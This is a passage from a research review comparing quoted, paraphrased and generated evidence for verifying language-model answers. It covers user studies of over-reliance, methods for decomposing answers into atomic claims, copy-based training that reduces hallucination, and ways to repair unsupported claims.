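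Part of the advantage of quotations came from the instructions, which told annotators to trust that every quotation matched its source word for word. They only had to check that the quotation wasn't taken out of context. Other readers can save the same time only if a program has already matched each quotation against the source.

### Results by type of question

Entailed answers had higher perceived utility than quoted ones for all four kinds of question, but paraphrasing alone did not always help. For the third-grader questions, perceived utility rose from quoted to paraphrased to entailed answers. One quoted answer about the Episcopal Church contained the words "bicameral" and "synodical", which the paraphrase replaced with simpler ones.

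For questions that required several facts, paraphrased answers did no better than quoted ones. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers described both directors but never answered the question, while the entailed answer began with "No". In a sample of quoted answers to such questions that were rated below the top for utility, about half failed to answer the question in this way. Health answers also improved only in entailed form, probably because the quoted ones were too long and paraphrasing did not shorten them.

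Worledge and colleagues recommend different points for different uses:

- Extractive or quoted answers suit high-stakes work in which the sources are already readable, such as a lawyer's search for relevant documents.
- Paraphrased or entailed answers suit high-stakes work that needs a new style, such as simplifying a medical record for a patient. An expert still has to check them.
- Abstractive answers suit low-stakes tasks such as brainstorming.

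The study's models are from 2024, so its exact figures are out of date. It also tested whole answers, so some of its results may not apply to atomic facts. Quotes did badly when the reader had to draw a conclusion from them, but in atomic inference the label already gives the conclusion. An editor who sees "contradiction" next to the 1988 purchase doesn't have to work out an answer from the span. Missing context will probably matter more for atoms, because a span can be much shorter than the study's quotes, which averaged 14.5 words.

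The study also did not test whether citations help people notice false answers. Annotators rated how useful an answer seemed, and they often could not tell whether it was true.

### Highlights can make wrong answers more convincing

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlighted evidence helps people judge a model's answer. HoT stands for highlighted chain of thought, where a chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model first repeats the question with tags around the important facts, then tags the places in its reasoning that use those facts. A program turns the tags into coloured highlights.

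The researchers chose 60 correct and 60 incorrect answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and made a second version of each without highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time (seconds) | 47 | 62 |
| Correct answers accepted (%) | 84.5 | 78.8 |
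| Wrong answers rejected (%) | 54.8 | 72.2 |

With highlights, students were about a quarter faster but missed far more errors. One question was how many field goals a player kicked in the fourth quarter of a football game. The passage mentions three, but the model highlighted and counted only two. A student who checked only the highlights would have seen two real field goals and accepted the wrong answer. Readers who check only highlighted atoms could make the same mistake if the decomposer overlooks a fact.

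The size of the effect is uncertain. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the answer as rejected. This rule probably raised the scores of the group without highlights, which was slower, on wrong answers and lowered them on correct ones, so the true gaps between the groups may be smaller than reported. The paper gives no significance test. If the groups were equal in size, the spread of the scores suggests that chance could easily explain the gain on correct answers but probably not the loss on wrong ones.

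Whether highlights help overall depends on how often the model is right. If that share is a, the reader's accuracy is

a × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Based on the students' scores, highlights raise readers' accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, highlights raise readers' accuracy from 78.2 to 81.5 per cent. But of every 1,000 answers, readers would accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28. A fact-checker might reasonably prefer to work without highlights despite the lower accuracy, because missing an error is usually worse for them than making an unnecessary check.

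### Copied passages compared with written explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of copied against rewritten support. Its 162 participants saw answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

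| Support | Seconds per judgment | Accurate judgments (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 74 |
| Copied paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 81 |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 41 |

The last column is an estimate from the two columns before it, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues confirm that people with written explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. This difference does not show up in overall accuracy because the same people accepted almost every correct answer.

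People did not trust the written explanations more than the copied paragraphs. But those who read the written explanations trusted the system that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the group that read the paragraphs. So asking readers whether they trust an explanation may not reveal its effect on them.

Copied paragraphs also led people to reject some correct answers. About 70 per cent of the answers were right, but people who saw paragraphs accepted fewer than 65 per cent. This happened mostly with lists and summaries, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain all the evidence.

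The experiment doesn't show that rewording caused the missed errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were usually arguments for that answer, while the paragraphs were neutral. Irons and colleagues think people missed errors because the explanations recommended an answer, and cite earlier research in which people noticed fewer errors when a machine suggested a decision than when it only gathered information. If they are right, copying alone may not keep users of atomic inference from missing errors, because a label such as "contradiction" is also a recommendation, whether the atom next to it is a copied span or a generated sentence.

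### Explanations with the evidence beside them

In that study, people who read written explanations could not open the article. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the evidence and found no such effect. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research.

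The group that saw an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 39 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the group that saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty and 36 per cent for the group that saw no real explanation. Explanation type made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which summarises the study, notes that earlier findings conflicted on whether explanations cause over-reliance. Access to the evidence may explain some of the conflict, although the two experiments here also differed in other ways.

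Explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83 per cent of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. Even the lower figures are high compared with earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, in which people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. Readers are therefore likely to check a copied span that opens the right passage on the same screen more often than a link to a whole document.

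Very short spans may also confuse readers. In the study, the explanations of uncertainty matched small fragments of the evidence and the claim, such as "expended to" with "invested in building", and some participants found these explanations confusing. Overall, though, participants rated them about as useful as the explanations of verdicts, which used longer quotes and more paraphrase.

Clear evidence can also seem more reliable than it is. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A copied span such as "in 1988" may seem more credible in the same way, even if it comes from an unreliable document.

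### Copied and rewritten atoms have not had a direct test

None of these experiments gave readers the same atomic facts in copied and rewritten form. No published user study seems to have done so, although Popovič and Färber have called for such studies and suggest fact-checking as one place to start.

Such a study could give every reader the same premise, hypothesis and labels, and vary only the wording of the atoms. One group would see "until it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988", and another would see the rewritten sentence that names the Ottawa Sun. Both groups would need to be able to open the full premise with one click, because the results of Irons and Warren suggest that access to the source may matter as much as the wording. A version without labels would show how much of any over-trust comes from the labels and how much from the atoms.

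The test would also have to include the typical errors of both methods, such as a generated fact with the wrong year and a copied span that omits "the company denied that". If it included only invented facts, copying would do better by design. It should mainly measure how many of these errors readers catch and how long they take, because readers may prefer the version in which they miss more errors.

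## Methods that combine copying with rewriting

A system can also keep most of the source's words and make only the changes a reader or verifier needs to judge a fact on its own. These methods differ in which words they copy and which they let a model change.

### Adding as little context as possible

One approach starts with a short fact and adds only the missing context, but it is hard to know how much to add. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the text is about the Swedish footballer, the claim has to identify her as the footballer, because an article about another Ann Jansson could otherwise confirm it. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more precisely, but few articles contain all these details, and a verifier might reject the claim because one is missing.

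Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two requirements. The claim must mean the same on its own as it did in its original context. Among the versions that meet this condition, the system should choose the version m with the largest |E(m)|, where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. For example, "rugby player" is a better description of Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents will support it.

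In practice, the method approximates this choice with a prompt. GPT-4 Turbo first checks whether several people share the subject's name and, if so, identifies the kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession. It then adds that detail to the claim, using the original text as context. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method relies on information the model learned in training, which may be wrong, and makes the model choose a person even when the text doesn't make clear who is meant.

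Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from model-written biographies of people who share a name. An answer counted as correct only if the verifier agreed with human annotators and relied on the article about the right person. The last three columns show human judgments of 25 sampled claims.

| Version of the claim | Words | Accuracy (%) | Right amount of context (%) | Too much (%) | Still ambiguous (%) |
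|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | 7.6 | 68.7 | – | – | – |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Molecular Facts | 15.0 | 74.7 | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2 | 16 | 56 | 28 |

Any added context helped the verifier, and accuracy was highest with the simple prompt, which added the most. But too much context makes errors harder to locate. For example, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". If the evidence doesn't describe the album as a compilation, the verifier may reject the claim even though the date is right. In a test with evidence written to expose this problem, Gunjal and Durrett found such unnecessary additions in 1.7 per cent of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6 per cent with the simple prompt. A biography can contain dozens of facts, so even a low rate can produce several misleading verdicts.

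Added context can also spread one error to several facts. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, use an invented biography that describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting this sentence gives three facts, two of them true: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Once a model adds context, all three mention the 1930s and are false, so the sentence's score falls from 67 per cent to 0. Adding context before splitting can instead raise the score, because the true fact that Tarantino is an American filmmaker then appears again for each sentence.

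DnDScore gives the verifier two versions of each fact, a bare one and a longer one with context. The verifier judges only the bare fact, such as "He was a director", and uses the longer version to identify "he". Scores depend heavily on the procedure. For the same set of biographies, the average score was 33.0 per cent when the verifier judged bare facts without context. It was 61.5 per cent when the system added context to each sentence before splitting it and also showed the verifier that fuller sentence. The higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, since repeated context may have inflated it.

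The same idea would suit copied spans. The verifier could judge "it was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988" with a rewritten sentence beside it that names the Ottawa Sun.

### Testing whether missing context matters

Some missing context doesn't need to be added to a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson test for this by searching for evidence on the claim and on a fuller version of it. The missing context matters if the two verdicts differ. One of their examples is a claim that "the court" secured Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The claim doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits, so the omission doesn't matter.

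A claim can also get the right verdict from the wrong evidence. If a text describes a Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and an extractor writes "Miller has been described as an architect", a search might confirm the claim with an article about a Miller who designs buildings. For 7.9 per cent of Claimify's claims, Google Search found evidence supporting both the claim and a fuller version of it, but the evidence for the claim did not support the fuller version. This matters as much as a wrong verdict if the reader sees the evidence as part of the explanation.

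For 5.8 per cent of the claims, the shorter version worked better because a search based on it found evidence that supported both versions, while a search based on the fuller version did not. Overall, 80.6 per cent of Claimify's claims had an acceptable result, compared with about 78 per cent for the other three extractors.

### Putting inferred words in brackets

Claimify also puts inferred context in brackets. If a user asks for celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains "John has called for peace", the claim becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Metropolitansky and Larson argue that the brackets are useful because inferred content is less reliable than content the sentence states.

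Bracketed clarifications would work well with extractive decomposition. The Ottawa Sun fact could read "it [the Ottawa Sun] was acquired by (then) Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation in 1988". The reader would know what "it" refers to and which words a model added. A program could remove the bracketed words and check that the rest matches the source exactly.

Claimify's claims would often fail that check, because it rewrites sentences and puts only inferred context in brackets. A reader couldn't tell from the brackets that a verb had been changed or a "may" dropped. Even if the text outside the brackets were copied exactly, a wrong name inside them would mislead a reader who didn't check it.

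### Asking a generative model to copy claims

HallDetect, the tool by Oukelmoun and colleagues for checking a model's answer against its source, uses a generative model as the decomposer, but the model is prompted to copy each claim exactly as it appears in the answer, even if the claim seems implausible or contradicts another. This is meant to keep the decomposer from silently correcting false claims.

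The same prompt asks for standalone sentences, which conflicts with exact copying whenever a claim contains a pronoun. Oukelmoun and colleagues name pronouns as the system's main weakness, since a pronoun without the name it refers to can lead to a false contradiction. HallDetect's clean-up step removes list numbers and punctuation but doesn't check that the claims match the answer. Such a check would be useful because small models often change words when told to quote. The prompt also allows at most ten claims, so errors in a long answer may go unchecked.

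To judge a claim, the system divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and compares the claim with every part, at most 31 in total. The score is

highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different parts. In the paper's worked example, the mayor praises a transit plan in the source but opposes it in the answer. With illustrative probabilities of 0.18 for entailment and 0.86 for contradiction, the claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. A single claim with a score of zero or less is enough to flag the whole answer.

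The table compares HallDetect, using Gemma 2 9B as the decomposer, to the same NLI model applied to the whole answer and source at once. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contained a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the system flagged.

| Texts | Whole answer: precision (%) | Whole answer: recall (%) | HallDetect: precision (%) | HallDetect: recall (%) |
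|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 83.3 | 51.7 | 64.3 | 96.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 20.8 | 45.5 | 20.9 | 81.8 |
| Summaries with planted errors | 57.1 | 39.2 | 59.3 | 95.2 |
| Medical answers | 35.7 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 98.0 |

HallDetect misses few hallucinations but raises many false alarms. On dialogue summaries, about four in five of its flags were wrong. An auditor may accept the false alarms if missing an error is much worse than checking a correct answer.

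These results don't show that copying helped. HallDetect also splits the answer and searches the source in parts, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare copied claims with paraphrased ones.

### Copying the relation and structuring the rest

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) copies a smaller part of each fact. It turns the fact into a triple of subject, relation and object, and adds qualifiers for details such as time or place. From "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", it extracts the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion.

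The prompt tells the model to copy the relation from the text and trim only what is necessary. The model must keep negations and words such as "may" and "can" in the relation, because losing them does the most damage to copied spans. For example, "The drug may damage the liver" would become (the drug, may damage, the liver). The model may rewrite the subject and object, and must replace pronouns with full names.

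Other rules cover attribution and conditions. For "Her opponent said that the mayor took bribes", the main triple must contain the opponent and "said", with the accusation as the object. A condition such as "if the buyer misses a payment" becomes a qualifier. However, the prompt's own examples don't always copy the relation. One changes "was awarded" to "award received", so the model may also reword relations instead of copying them.

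Keeping qualifiers separate allows partial scores. The verifier identifies which part is wrong. The triple counts as one unit, and so does each qualifier. If only the year in the French example is wrong, the fact scores two out of three, while a system that keeps the whole sentence as one claim would give it zero.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with RefChecker, which uses plain triples, and VeriScore, which writes sentences. The table shows the results on two kinds of text when Qwen3.5-397B both extracted and judged the facts.

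| System | Entailed, biographies (%) | Entailed, varied topics (%) | Self-contained, biographies (%) | Self-contained, varied topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 99.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 91.3 |
| VeriScore | 99.6 | 97.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
| TriQua | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 95.4 |

On varied topics, TriQua stayed closest to the source, while VeriScore's facts were easier to understand on their own. Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore sometimes made its claims clearer by adding context that the source didn't contain. A second judge model gave the same ranking on varied topics but agreed only moderately with the first on individual facts.

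TriQua's scores for 157 biographies were also slightly closer to human scores than those of the other systems, with an average error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. On short claims that came with their evidence, judging the whole claim worked better than any of the three systems. With Qwen3.5-397B, F1 was 86.2 per cent without splitting and 85.9 per cent with TriQua. With a smaller Qwen model the gap grew to four points, partly because TriQua rejects a claim if any part of it fails. None of these tests isolates the effect of the rule about copying relations.

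### Training a model to copy more

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, treat copying as a matter of degree. If A is an answer and f is a fragment copied from the source, they measure

Coverage = (1/|A|) Σ |f|

Density = (1/|A|) Σ |f|²

where |A| and |f| are lengths in tokens. Suppose that an answer of 20 words contains copied fragments of 10 and 5 words. Coverage is 0.75 and density is 6.25. If the same 15 words are scattered singly through the answer, coverage is still 0.75 but density falls to 0.75.

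Across six models that answered the same 839 questions, those that copied more hallucinated less. Six models are few, and they differ in many other ways, so Long and colleagues also tested prompts that increase copying:

- CP-Order selects sentences from the source and only puts them in order.
- CP-Link also writes short transitions between them, of at most 15 words.
- CP-Refine has one model write an answer and another ask for more copying, better relevance and natural English.

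The table shows DeepSeek-V3's averages over three datasets. Two automatic checkers measured faithfulness to the source. A language model produced the hallucination rating by comparing answers in pairs, and a higher rating means fewer hallucinations. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Prompt | Faithfulness (%) | Hallucination rating | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer strictly from the text | 71.9 | 1,477 | 42.6 |
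| CP-Order | 91.0 | 1,573 | 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 80.5 | 1,390 | 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 1,583 | 26.1 |

CP-Refine struck the best balance between copying and fluency, copying far more than an ordinary answer does while still producing fluent text. The high faithfulness scores are partly a result of the copying itself, because a checker will nearly always accept a sentence copied from the source.

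More surprisingly, the judge rated CP-Link below the ordinary answers with three of the four models tested. CP-Order selects sentences with the same prompt, so CP-Link's transitions are the likely cause. A word such as "therefore" between two copied sentences can add a connection that the source doesn't contain. With DeepSeek-V3, CP-Link did especially badly when the judge looked for unsupported connections.

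Long and colleagues then used 365 questions to train small models to prefer high-copying answers. They tested the models on FaithEval, which contains texts altered to contradict common knowledge. An answer is correct if it matches the text, even when the text is false. A decomposer likewise needs to extract false claims without correcting them.

The trained models answered 89 to 93 per cent of the questions correctly, 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points more than the best competing method for each model. These accuracy gains don't directly measure how much hallucination fell. The comparison also favours the new method, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but the models had still been trained on the same kind of task.

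The training covered correct answers as well as copying. Where a correct answer was available, the researchers added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to some of the rejected ones. Without this step, accuracy on another dataset often fell close to that of the untrained model. Training without the high-copying responses also lowered accuracy.

The benefit of training depends on whether the source contains a clear answer to copy. On medical questions that experts had easily agreed on, training raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 75.5 to 86.9 per cent. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 48.9 to 51.3 per cent, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly.

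### Deleting, copying or rewriting unsupported claims

A system can also use copying and rewriting to repair a claim after the verifier rejects it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three repair methods on answers that language models had written from supplied documents. People had marked the unsupported passages in these answers.

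A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and a program split these into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The 3,014 claims below 0.50 went to repair. One of them was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible prison term but not the date of the arrest.

| Repair | Result |
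|---|---|
| Delete | The whole claim disappears |
| Replace with source text | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rewrite | She could face 15 years in prison. |

Deletion lost the supported half of the claim, while the other two repairs kept it. Three language models judged every answer before and after repair. An answer counted as hallucinated if the judge found at least one unsupported passage.

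| Treatment | Text kept (%) | Hallucinated, Qwen judge (%) | Hallucinated, Llama judge (%) | Hallucinated, Gemma judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| Delete | 64.3 | 54.4 | 65.3 | 95.0 |
| Replace with source text | about 75 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 96.4 |
| Rewrite | 80.1 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 97.7 |

All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order. Deletion removed the most hallucination and the most text, and rewriting removed the least of both. The size of the effect is much less certain, since deletion lowered the hallucination rate by 39 points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. Qwen was also the verifier, so it was partly judging the results of its own decisions.

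The treatments in the table are nested, so it does not directly compare copying with rewriting. The source-text treatment replaced only 766 of the 3,014 claims and deleted the rest because no acceptable replacement was available. The rewriting treatment, shown in the "rewrite" row, accepted 913 rewrites, fell back on source text for 459 claims and deleted the other 1,642, more than half of the total.

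Rewriting may be no riskier than copying source text for each additional claim kept. Allowing source text kept 766 more claims than deletion and raised the hallucination rate, measured with Qwen, by 7.5 points. Also allowing rewriting kept another 606 claims and raised the rate by a further 3.3 points. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups of claims may differ in difficulty.

Copied text can also be true but irrelevant. One claim described a restaurant: "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The source-text treatment replaced it with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming". The replacement comes from the source, but it criticizes the menu instead of praising the ambiance. The rewriting treatment kept "The ambiance is classy and casual".

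The verifier sent many sound claims to repair. On the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match with the human annotations, its precision was 0.40, so about 60 per cent of the claims it rejected contained nothing that people had marked as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5 per cent of the 176 flagged answers that people had considered clean. The judges were also unreliable on these answers, and even the most accurate one rated only 25.6 per cent of them as clean before any repair.

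Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, complete or fluent. The share of text kept is a poor substitute because it includes the sentence about the menu. The hallucination rate alone is also a poor guide, because a system can lower it by deleting more text.
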